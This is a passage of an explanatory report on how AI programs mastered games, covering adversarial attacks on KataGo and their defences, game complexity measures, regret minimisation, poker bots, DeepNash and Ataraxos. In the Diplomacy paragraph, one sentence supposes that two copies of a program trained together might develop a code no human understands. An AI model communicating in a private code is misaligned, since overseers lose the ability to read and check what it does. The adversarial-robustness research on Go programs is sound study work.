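Whether these advantages matter depends on the claim. If the claim is only that AlphaStar can win games of StarCraft, fast commands are legitimate. If the claim is that it makes better strategic decisions than professionals, the match should limit both sides to similar speed and information. It is easy to lose this distinction in a summary. Korzekwa's table has AI progress from "beginner to superhuman" ending in 2018, although his text makes only the weaker claim.

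### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

Even a fair match against a champion may not reveal a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training another program, called an adversarial policy, only to beat it. The adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run this network on any position but did not use its internal parameters.

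A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary led KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed too. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

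They trained a second adversary against this patched version. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's network evaluated these cyclic groups so poorly that its estimated chance of winning often stayed above 99% until one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the cyclic adversary still won most games. Search is measured in visits, the simulations the program runs before each move. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

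The adversary is a weak Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it convincingly, as *Human games* documents. KataGo can beat top professionals, the adversary can beat KataGo, and a novice can beat the adversary, a cycle that a single rating scale can't represent.

People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

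Other Go programs share the weakness. KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalled in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* finding the same misjudgements in other programs in about 2020 or 2021. Human players later used cyclic attacks to beat several of these programs. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before their work, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

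### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with cyclic groups as starting points for a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%. With this training, KataGo won 94.1% of games against the original adversary by May 2023, even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

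Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the other two alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained new attacks on each defended program.

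| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023) | retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023) | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more attack positions (May 2024) | cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
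| Nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, leads KataGo to give up two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing.

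The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board* reports that the December 2023 network also did better with more search, with the retrained cyclic attack's win rate falling from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. But 512 visits is well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider superhuman for this network, and the attacks often took little compute. The gift attack used 6% as much as KataGo's training.

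A defended program usually learned to handle the rings it had seen, but not rings of a different size or with different stones inside. Humans find these differences unimportant. The transformer result suggests that the convolutional network is not the main cause of this weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that share its own misjudgements. They propose training against a much wider range of attacks, but in their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence.

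*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs reduced the original cyclic adversary's success rate from about 70% to 24%. However, KataGo's first defence also did well against that adversary, then failed against a retrained one. No published defence appears to have withstood a determined attack trained against it.

### What an attack reveals about exploitability

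No one can compute KataGo's exploitability exactly, because this would require a perfect opponent. But a perfect opponent would do at least as well as any known attack, so each attack gives a lower bound on its exploitability. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, so the value of the game is 0. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 version of KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the cyclic adversary and lost 97.3%, so its average score was 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946. Its exploitability was therefore at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

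For the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, the same calculation gives 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12, so its exploitability is at least 0.12. This doesn't prove that the newer version's true exploitability is lower, since a better attack may exist.

KataGo can therefore be superhuman in ordinary matches and still be almost as exploitable as a program can be. By contrast, Cepheus's computed exploitability also covers opponents that nobody has thought of.

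Stratego programs have no such guarantee. Perolat and colleagues trained DeepNash to approach a Nash equilibrium. Measuring a strategy's exploitability requires finding the best response to it, which they acknowledge is infeasible in a game this large. The evidence for Ataraxos comes from games against humans and older bots. Niemeijer had three weeks to find a weakness. Human players had KataGo for about three years before they learned how to beat it from an attack that a program discovered.

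## What makes one game harder than another?

Researchers usually measure the size of a game in two ways, but neither measure is much help in judging how hard the game is without further information. Go's much larger size is still a common explanation for why programs overtook the best human chess players in 1997 but did not overtake the best Go players until 2016.

### Two measures of size

State-space complexity is the number of legal positions that players can reach from the start. Allis used tic-tac-toe to show how to estimate it. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. The number of crosses must equal the number of noughts or exceed it by one, which leaves 6,046. Some of these could arise only if play continued after the game was over, and excluding them gives the exact figure of 5,478. In larger games, researchers can draw arrangements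 at random and check what share is legal. Ten such samples of 1,000 tic-tac-toe arrangements gave an average estimate of 5,479.

Game-tree complexity is the number of end points in the tree a program would have to search to find the game's value by trying every move. A position counts once for every route that leads to it, so the tree can be much larger than the state space. The usual approximation is *b*^*d*, where *b* is the average number of legal moves and *d* is the average length of a game, counting each player's moves separately. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, which gives 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, which gives 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰.

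Hsu (2024), in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, lists both measures as powers of ten, so that 46 stands for 10⁴⁶:

| Game | Positions (log₁₀) | Game tree (log₁₀) | Year solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | 10 | 50 | 1993 |
| Awari | 12 | 32 | 2002 |
| Connect Four | 14 | 21 | 1988 |
| Checkers | 21 | 31 | 2007 |
| Othello | 28 | 58 | 2023 (claimed) |
| Qubic | 30 | 34 | 1980 |
| Draughts (10×10) | 30 | 54 | – |
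| Chess | 46 | 123 | – |
| Shogi | 71 | 226 | – |
| Go-Moku | 105 | 70 | 1992 |
| Go | 172 | 360 | – |

Qubic is tic-tac-toe on a 4×4×4 cube. Some of these figures are rough, such as Allis's estimates of 10¹⁸ positions for checkers and close to 10⁵⁰ for chess.

The game tree also overstates the work needed for a proof. A program that always tried the best move first would examine only about the square root of the number of positions in the tree. For checkers this would be about 3 × 10¹⁵, not far from the 10¹⁴ that the forward search covered with the help of its endgame database. For Othello it would be 10²⁹, but Takizawa's search covered only about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. In 1994 Allis thought Othello could be solved in the coming decades only if someone discovered an unknown structure in the game.

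### A four-way division of games

Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) used the two measures to ask which games could be solved and how. Their survey divides games into four groups. The examples of solved games below come from *Games solved*, Hsu's (2013) lecture slides on the survey.

| | Small game tree | Large game tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Few positions** | any method works (Connect Four, Qubic) | brute force, if anything (nine men's morris) |
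| **Many positions** | knowledge of the game, if anything (Go-Moku) | no current method works (chess, Go) |

If a game has few positions, a computer can store the value of each one, however many routes lead to it. A program may be able to search a small game tree forwards without visiting most of the game's positions, as long as it can identify the moves that matter. Van den Herik and colleagues concluded that the size of the tree matters more than the number of positions.

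Heule and Rothkrantz objected that the division does not explain the order in which researchers solved games. Of the eight solved games they considered, Qubic was solved first, although five of the others have fewer positions and four of those five also have smaller trees. Awari is small by both measures, so any method should have worked, but it stayed unsolved until 2002, and then only brute force worked. A lack of interest may partly explain the delay, since Allis had said that solving awari was not a high priority.

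The boundaries between the groups also move as computers improve. In 1994, Allis put the limit for listing every position at about 10¹¹ positions. Hsu puts the limit since 2007 at about 10¹³, but that is too low, because Müller reports that a supercomputer solved Pentago, which has 3 × 10¹⁵ positions, in 2014. Chess has about 10³⁰ times as many positions as Pentago.

Heule and Rothkrantz preferred to measure difficulty by solution size, the number of positions for which a proof must store a move or a strategy. This was 2,929 for Qubic, 138,790 for Go-Moku and 889 billion for awari. Solution size is known only after a game has been solved, so it explains past results better than it predicts new ones. To judge unsolved games, they asked which known solving techniques would work on each, and on that basis expected checkers and 15×15 Hex to be solved within the decade. They were right about checkers,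 but Müller's 2023 list of Hex solutions goes no further than one opening on the 10×10 board.

### Why Go-Moku was easier to solve than chess

In Go-Moku, two players take turns placing stones on a 15×15 board, and the first to get five in a row wins. The game has around 10⁵⁹ times as many positions as chess, but Allis proved in 1992 that Black, who moves first, can force a win.

The proof depends on threats. If Black has four stones in a row with an empty point at one end, White must block there or lose immediately. Black can then place a stone that makes another threat, and continue until one stone makes two threats at once and White cannot block both. White has at most a few sensible replies to each threat, so the tree hardly branches. Allis's program had a special search that looked only for these sequences.

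The proof needs only one good move for Black in each position, but it must cover every move by White. After Black's opening move in the centre, White has 35 different replies, counting mirror images and rotations once. After White's second move, the stored proof contains 7,227 positions. White then has about 220 legal third moves in each position, but on average only about three needed their own entry, mostly because the others lost at once to a sequence of threats. The number of positions peaks after White's third move, and the longest line in the proof is 35 moves. The calculation took 11.9 days of processor time on workstations that Allis could use only outside office hours.

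This approach works only if a game can end suddenly and one side has a large advantage. Professional renju, a version of Go-Moku, lacks such an advantage because its opening rules give both players nearly equal chances. Allis thought it would remain unsolvable for the foreseeable future. Chess can also end suddenly, but Heule and Rothkrantz estimate that a winning sequence of threats becomes available only after far more than 20 turns. If chess is a draw, as most experts believe, a proof would also need a strategy for each side that avoids losing whatever the other side plays.

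Working backwards from the end of the game helps less in chess than in checkers. The database behind the checkers proof covered positions with up to ten of the 24 pieces, while the complete chess databases in Müller's 2023 survey stop at positions with seven of the 32.

A program that only has to play well avoids most of the work of solving a game. Müller points out that a player can consider a few promising moves for both sides, whereas a solver must consider every move by the losing side, however bad. The size of a game therefore limits proofs much more directly than it limits playing strength.

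### Measuring hidden information

If two Stratego players turned all their pieces face up, the positions and legal moves would stay the same, and so would both measures of size. But the game would now be one of perfect information, which needs quite different methods.

Connect Four and heads-up limit hold'em are similar in size, but hold'em took far more computation. Connect Four has about 10¹⁴ positions, and hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. By 1994, Allis's program could solve Connect Four in under 25 hours on one processor. The hold'em computation took 900 core-years on much faster machines and gave only a close approximation of a solution. The two counts are not quite equivalent, since each decision point in hold'em covers every hand the opponent might have. The games also differ in how a program can solve them. A Connect Four program can discard a move for good once it finds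 a reply that refutes it. In poker, the right probability for each action at one decision point depends on the probabilities at many others, so the program had to keep going back to adjust them.

A more useful measure for such games is the number of private situations a player could be in, given everything that both players can see. In Texas hold'em each player holds two of 52 cards, which gives 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands. A Stratego player arranges 40 pieces, some of which are identical. The number of arrangements is

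40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³

where each factor below the line corrects for a set of identical pieces. This agrees with the figure of over 10³³ given by Sokota and colleagues.

The most successful poker methods track, for each player, how likely every possible hand is given the play so far. In the three-card poker game from the first section, a player who does not hold the queen is equally likely to have the king or the jack. If this player always bets with the king and bets with the jack one time in three, a bet changes the probabilities to ¾ for the king and ¼ for the jack. Betting with the jack works only because the same player would also bet with the king, so the program has to choose its actions for all possible hands together, not just for the hand it holds.

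The cost of this approach grows with the length of the list. The table below assumes four bytes for each entry:

| Game | Private situations per player | Memory for one list |
|---|---|---|
| Three-card poker | 3 | 12 bytes |
| Texas hold'em | 1,326 | 5 kilobytes |
| Barrage Stratego | 20,160 | 81 kilobytes |
| Omaha poker (four cards each) | 270,725 | 1.1 megabytes |
| Bridge | 6.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 terabytes |
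| Stratego | 1.4 × 10³³ | 5.6 × 10³³ bytes |

A search may need lists for thousands of positions, and a neural network that evaluates a position would need an input for every entry. This stops being practical somewhere between Omaha and bridge, unless the program can group similar hands. Stratego is so far beyond the limit that faster computers would not help, and Sokota and colleagues say this is why the poker methods did not transfer.

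These counts are only a rough guide. Many Stratego arrangements are absurd, such as those with the flag in the front row, and battles reveal pieces as the game goes on. Barrage has far less hidden information than full Stratego, because players can see where all eight enemy pieces stand and only have to work out which is which. Yet Ataraxos was the first program to outperform top humans at both games, so the amount of hidden information cannot be the only reason people stayed ahead for so long.

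### What complexity theory proves

Computer scientists classify difficulty more formally, by how the work grows as a problem gets larger. They therefore study families of games, such as chess on an *n* × *n* board with more pieces as *n* increases. A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess generalised to an *n* × *n* board is EXPTIME-complete. This means that any algorithm that can decide the winner from every position needs time that grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰. Robson proved the same for Go, under the basic rule against immediate recapture, and for checkers. Hex is in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the input size. Solving Hex probably still takes exponential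 time, but nobody has proved it.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is a different kind of problem because Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. In 2006, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, followed by Chen and Deng, showed that finding one is PPAD-complete, even for two players whose interests are not strictly opposed. Solving a PPAD problem is like following a one-way path through an enormous maze. The path must end, and its end is an answer, but reaching it may take exponentially many steps. A fast method for finding equilibria could be used to solve every other problem in PPAD quickly, and most researchers consider it unlikely that such a method exists.

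Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds an equilibrium in time that grows only as a power of the game's size. Two-player poker is difficult because the game is so large.

Cooperation can be harder still. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in 2000 that planning for a team is NEXP-complete when the members share a goal but each sees only part of the situation. This means no algorithm can solve all such problems in time that grows as a fixed power of their size. If a player makes one of two possible observations on each turn, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories after 20 turns, and a strategy needs an action for each. With two actions to choose from, there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible plans for that turn alone, and the best plan for one player depends on the plans of the others. If the players could share everything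 they saw, they could act as a single player, and the problem would probably be much easier.

None of these theorems shows that a particular game is too hard to solve. Ordinary chess has one board size and a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the right move for each. Generalised checkers is in the same complexity class as generalised chess, but checkers on the standard board has been solved. The theorems also concern the hardest positions in a family of games, and the starting position may be easier. In Hex, Nash's argument shows which player wins from an empty board of any size, although deciding the winner from an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete.

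The theorems also apply to exact answers, while a superhuman program only needs to make fewer or smaller mistakes than people. The theorems do rule out a general method for solving games of a given kind that still needs little compute as the games get larger. Solving 6×6 Go would therefore give little reason to expect a solution for 19×19.

### Does size predict when programs overtake people?

The dates below are approximate. "By" means that the evidence was in place by that year, though the program may have been ahead earlier.

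| Game | Positions (log₁₀) | Game tree (log₁₀) | Programs ahead of the best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine men's morris | 10 | 50 | by 1993 |
| Awari | 12 | 32 | by 1994 |
| Othello | 28 | 58 | by 1994 |
| Checkers | 21 | 31 | by 1996 |
| Chess | 46 | 123 | 1997 |
| Go | 172 | 360 | 2016 |
| Shogi | 71 | 226 | by 2017 |

The ranking matches the order fairly well, since programs overtook humans first at the four smallest games, then at chess, and last at the two largest. But seven games is a small sample, and size is a poor guide to the time between one game and the next. The chess tree is 10⁶⁵ times as large as the Othello tree, but programs overtook humans at chess only about three years later. Go's tree is 10¹³⁴ times as large as shogi's, but the shogi program Ponanza beat the reigning Meijin, the holder of one of shogi's most prestigious titles, the year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol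 at Go.

Some of these dates also depend on when somebody arranged a match. Logistello beat the Othello world champion 6–0 in 1997, the same year as Deep Blue's victory, but Allis had reported in 1994 that several Othello programs were clearly stronger than any human.

Some games outside the table are clearer exceptions. Backgammon has 21 distinct dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so a game of 55 turns gives a tree of roughly 420⁵⁵ ≈ 10¹⁴⁴, larger than that of chess. Yet by 1993 the program TD-Gammon was close to world-champion level, and it lost a match to the former champion Bill Robertie by one point, 40 to 39. It looked just a few moves ahead and relied on a neural network that had learned to judge positions. Draughts is an exception in the opposite direction. Its tree is smaller than Othello's, but in 2012 Alexander Schwarzman, a several-time world champion, still beat the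 program Maximus with one win and five draws.

A game with fewer positions can be harder for programs. Go on a 9×9 board is perhaps the best example. It has at most 3⁸¹ ≈ 4 × 10³⁸ positions, many fewer than chess, but programs mastered chess first. As late as 2008, it was news when the program MoGo won one of three 9×9 games against the professional Catalin Taranu. Allis had explained in 1994 that Go players judge groups of stones by recognising patterns, and that programs lacking this knowledge could not make up for it by searching more deeply. A beginner who had played a few hundred games could beat the best programs of the time. AlphaGo's neural networks later largely removed this obstacle.

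A game can also look hard because few people have tried to build a strong program for it. Allis thought Chinese chess programs lagged behind chess programs mainly because fewer people worked on them.

### Difficulties that size leaves out

A system that learns by self-play needs a simulator, a program that applies the rules and produces the next position. Ataraxos's main training run took 208 billion game steps. Sokota and colleagues designed their simulator to handle roughly 10 million steps a second. At that speed, the simulation alone would take about six hours, compared with more than six years at 1,000 steps a second. Board games are easy to simulate quickly, but a modern video game may not be, and a negotiation with real people runs only at human speed.

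Long games also make learning harder. Ataraxos's run included 163 million finished games, so each lasted nearly 1,300 steps on average. The program therefore received a result only about once every 1,300 steps, and it had to work out which of those steps had contributed to it. A poker hand, by contrast, ends after a few decisions. Game-tree complexity grows with the length of a game, but it measures only the increase in possible continuations, not the difficulty of learning from infrequent results.

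Language is even harder to count. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages, but most of them are nonsense, so the figure is almost meaningless. In the version of Diplomacy where players negotiate, the rules don't determine what a promise means or whether anyone will believe it. A simulator can compute the result of the players' orders, but not how a person will react to a suspicious message. Two copies of a program that train together might also develop a code that no human understands.

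In Hanabi, the difficulty depends on who the partner is. A hint about a card's colour could mean "play this card" or "do not discard it", depending on what the players have agreed. A program playing with a copy of itself can rely on conventions from training, but an unfamiliar partner may read the same hint differently. The positions, legal moves and hidden cards are the same in both cases, so any measure of difficulty based on the rules alone would be the same for both.

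## How did AI systems win two-player games with hidden information?

An equilibrium strategy for a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average if the program plays each seat equally often, so the problem is to find a strategy close enough to equilibrium. Poker programs did this with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. CFR doesn't scale to Stratego, so researchers used modified forms of self-play there instead. Researchers now disagree about whether the specialised methods are still worth the effort.

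### Regret matching in rock-paper-scissors

The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the strategy the player used. Regret matching keeps a running total of regret for each action and chooses actions with probability proportional to their positive totals. If no total is positive, it chooses among all actions with equal probability.

Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both start by always playing rock, since they would already be at equilibrium if they started by playing each move with equal probability. They then make identical changes to their strategies, so each averages zero in every round.

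In round 1, paper would have earned 1 point against rock and scissors would have lost 1. Only paper has a positive total, so both players switch to paper. In round 2, rock would have lost 1 point against paper and scissors would have earned 1. The total for scissors is now 0 and the total for paper is still 1, so both play paper again. After round 3, paper and scissors both have a total of 1, so each player then chooses paper half the time and scissors half the time.

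| Round | Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Total regrets after the round | Average strategy so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −2, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.25, 0.63, 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | −1.5, −0.25, 1.75 | 0.20, 0.55, 0.25 | 0.35 |
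| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −1.25, 1.75 | 0.17, 0.46, 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, −2.25, 1.75 | 0.14, 0.39, 0.46 | 0.25 |

By round 7 the players always choose scissors, which an opponent could beat every time, so their current strategy is no better than in round 1. But the average of all seven strategies has an exploitability of only 0.25, and this falls over time, though not in every round.

In this example, the exploitability of the average equals the largest total regret divided by the number of rounds. With regret matching, the sum of the squares of the positive totals rises by at most 2 per round, so the largest total is at most √(2*t*) after *t* rounds. The exploitability of the average is therefore at most √(2*t*)/*t* = √(2/*t*), which is 0.1 after 200 rounds and 0.01 after 20,000.

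### From one decision to a whole game

CFR applies regret matching separately at every information set. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Both players start by choosing all their actions with equal probability.
2. The program goes through the game and works out, at each information set, how much more each action would earn than the current strategy.
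3. It multiplies this difference by the probability that chance and the other player's choices lead to that information set. The result is the counterfactual regret.
4. It adds the result to the running total for the action and sets the new probabilities by regret matching.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, then returns the average strategy.

Step 3 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the decision. "Counterfactual" means that the program evaluates the decision as if the player had tried to reach it. Otherwise, the program would learn little about situations that its current strategy avoids.

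In the three-card poker example, the first player holds the queen and faces a bet after declining to bet. In the first iteration, the opponent bets half the time with either the king or the jack. Compared with folding, calling gains 3 chips against the jack and loses 1 against the king, for an average gain of 1. The current strategy calls half the time and gains 0.5 on average, so always calling is 0.5 chips better. The first player receives the queen one time in three and the opponent bets half the time, so the counterfactual regret for calling is 0.5 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The regret for folding is −1/12, so in the second iteration the player always calls in this situation.

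Meanwhile, the opponent has learned to bet with every jack, because the other player folded half the time in the first iteration. In the second iteration the other player always calls with the queen or king, so each bluff loses two chips instead of one. The regret for bluffing falls, and the two strategies keep adjusting to each other. Their averages approach an equilibrium because, in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies must be close to an equilibrium when both have little average regret. A variant of this method produced Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em.

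### What no-limit hold'em added

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any number of chips, up to all the chips they have. The game tree therefore has about 10¹⁶⁴ positions, far too many for a program to store a probability for each action. Poker researchers used three ideas to work around this problem.

One method was abstraction. The program treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes, then uses CFR to solve this smaller game. The resulting strategy can be weak in the real game, particularly against bet sizes that the smaller game left out.

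Another was re-solving, which means working out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play. This is harder than in chess, where a program can search from the current position alone. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives the example of a poker player with two kings. If the search covered only situations in which the player holds the kings, the simulated opponent would respond as if it could see them. The search therefore has to include every hand the player might hold, given what both players can see.

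Re-solving also has to avoid giving the opponent new opportunities earlier in the hand. Suppose a program changes its play after large bets in a way that does better on average but loses more to one hand. An opponent with that hand can then make a large bet to exploit the change. The program DeepStack therefore recorded how much the opponent could already expect to win with each possible hand, and looked for a new strategy that would not increase any of those amounts.

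The third idea was to use learned values to avoid searching to the end of the hand. DeepStack's neural network took the pot, the public cards and the probability of every hand for both players as input, and returned a value for each hand. A single value per position, as in AlphaGo Zero, isn't enough. For example, if the first player in the turn-based version of rock-paper-scissors evaluates each choice against an opponent who plays all three options equally, every choice is worth 0, so the search wouldn't rule out always playing rock.

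DeepStack re-solved the game at every decision and used this network to evaluate positions a few actions ahead. Libratus began with a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game, then re-solved the later betting rounds in more detail during play. Between sessions, it also calculated responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used but the simplified game had left out.

In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) reported results from 44,852 hands that their system played against 33 professional players. DeepStack won 0.492 big blinds per hand, or 0.486 after the researchers corrected for luck with AIVAT. For comparison, a player who folded every hand would lose 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. Only 11 of the 33 players finished the 3,000 hands the researchers had requested.

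Libratus played 120,000 hands in its 20-day match in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm (2018) reported in *Superhuman AI for Heads-up No-limit Poker* that it won by 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total. That margin is less than a third of DeepStack's, but the result is better evidence of superhuman play because the opponents were leading specialists in the two-player game and had the whole match to look for weaknesses.

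### The limits of the poker approach

DeepStack and Libratus use methods that track every hand a player might hold. Stratego has far too many hidden arrangements for this, as the previous section explained. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) add that CFR is hard to use in long games with many available actions, like Stratego, because expanding the game tree from any position takes a lot of computation.

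Search can work in games well beyond poker if it doesn't need to list every position consistent with public information. Fog of War chess is an example. Its rules are close to those of ordinary chess, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, so the players have very little knowledge in common. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General Search Techniques without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, presented Obscuro, a program that searches from a sample of the possible positions instead of all of them. They reported that it was stronger than the previous best program and the best human players, and called it superhuman.

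A related technique limits how far the search follows each player's reasoning about what the other knows. Kubíček and Lisý note that it still leaves too many possibilities in the largest games they study. The Stratego programs DeepNash and Ataraxos instead relied on self-play with neural networks.

### DeepNash: making self-play settle

Ordinary self-play has the same problem as the current strategy in the table above, which kept moving from one option to the next. CFR deals with this by averaging, but it is difficult to average millions of versions of a neural network. Perolat and colleagues changed the learning process so that the current strategy itself would settle. Their method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, has three steps:

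1. Choose a reference strategy for each player. Subtract *η* ln(*π*(*a*)/*π*ref(*a*)) from a player's reward whenever that player chooses action *a*, and add the same amount to the opponent's reward. Here *π*(*a*) is the current probability of the action, *π*ref(*a*) is its probability in the reference strategy, and *η* sets the size of the penalty.
2. Let both players learn in this modified game, increasing the probability of actions that do better than average, until their strategies stop changing.
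3. Use the resulting strategies as the new references, and repeat.

The penalty gives the modified game a single resting point, and the team proved that learning reaches it. This point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, but the sequence of resting points approaches one.

Perolat and colleagues illustrated the method with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. In the example, *η* is 0.2 and both reference strategies give heads a probability of 99.9%. At the end of the first round of learning, the first player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the second 26.3%.

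At the resting point, the logarithm of a player's odds of choosing heads equals its reference value plus 1/*η* times the advantage of heads over tails. For the first player, the reference value is ln 999 ≈ 6.9. Heads earns 0.263 − 0.737 = −0.474 on average and tails earns +0.474, so heads has an advantage of −0.948. With *η* = 0.2, the log odds are 6.9 − 0.948/0.2 ≈ 2.2, so the first player chooses heads about 90% of the time. By the same equations, the first and second players choose heads about 47% and 39% of the time after the second round, and 48% and 50% after the third.

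The proof applies to exact updates, while DeepNash used a neural network and estimated values from sampled games. The network gave every legal move some probability, which led to occasional bad moves, so the team added a step that removed very unlikely moves. DeepNash did not search during play, because the researchers considered the number of possible hidden arrangements too large.

### Ataraxos: large changes early, small changes late

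DeepNash's reference strategy changes during training, whereas Ataraxos keeps the same reference for moving pieces throughout. That reference picks a movable piece at random, then picks a random legal move for it. As training proceeds, Ataraxos reduces the penalty for departing from this reference.

Sokota and colleagues reduced the size of the updates as they weakened the penalty. Early in training, a strong penalty keeps play close to random, so large updates can improve the strategy quickly without sending it into cycles. Later, the penalty has to be weak because good play is far from random. Small updates then keep the learning stable. The penalty's coefficient was 0.05/*n*^0.3 at training iteration *n*, so it fell from 0.05 to about 0.002 over roughly 42,000 iterations. The learning rate, which scales each update, stayed at 10⁻⁴ for about the first 2,300 iterations and then fell gradually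 to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The program remained weak when the team reduced the penalty too slowly. If they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast but then became too predictable, which limited further learning and often made it easy to exploit.

After this training, the team trained the belief network on games that the final program played against itself. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, so each prediction takes the earlier ones into account. Before each move, Ataraxos then searches as follows:

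1. It samples possible sets of hidden pieces from the belief network, about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
2. It tries each legal move with each sample and plays on until it has looked 40 moves ahead, using its trained network for both sides. This takes about 1,000 simulated continuations in total.
3. For each legal move, it averages the network's estimates of the final positions. Call this average *q*(*a*), on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1.
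4. It makes one more update to its strategy, for this decision only, and chooses a move at random from the updated probabilities.

The update formula is

*π*search(*a*) ∝ [exp(*q*(*a*)) × *ρ*(*a*)^*α* × *π*(*a*)^*β*]^(1/(*α* + *β*))

where *π* is the trained network's strategy and *ρ* is the random reference strategy. In the match against Niemeijer, *α* was 0.002 and *β* was 0.02. The larger *β* is, the closer the result stays to the trained strategy.

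Suppose there are two legal moves, equally likely under *ρ*. The trained network gives move A 10% and move B 90%, but the search estimates that A is better by 0.02, or about one percentage point in the chance of winning. The ratio of A's new probability to B's is exp(0.02/0.022) × (1/9)^(0.02/0.022) ≈ 2.48 × 0.136 ≈ 0.34, so A's new probability is about 25%. If the network had given both moves equal probability, it would be 71%.

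The team tested the search by changing one setting at a time:

| Version | Elo rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |
| Full search | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |
| 10 moves ahead instead of 40 | 2,189 | 2,165–2,215 |
| 200 simulated continuations instead of 1,000 | 2,189 | 2,164–2,216 |
| No penalty for departing from random play | 2,174 | 2,138–2,215 |
| Beliefs based on random play instead of the belief network | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
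| No penalty for departing from the trained strategy | 1,733 | 1,701–1,761 |

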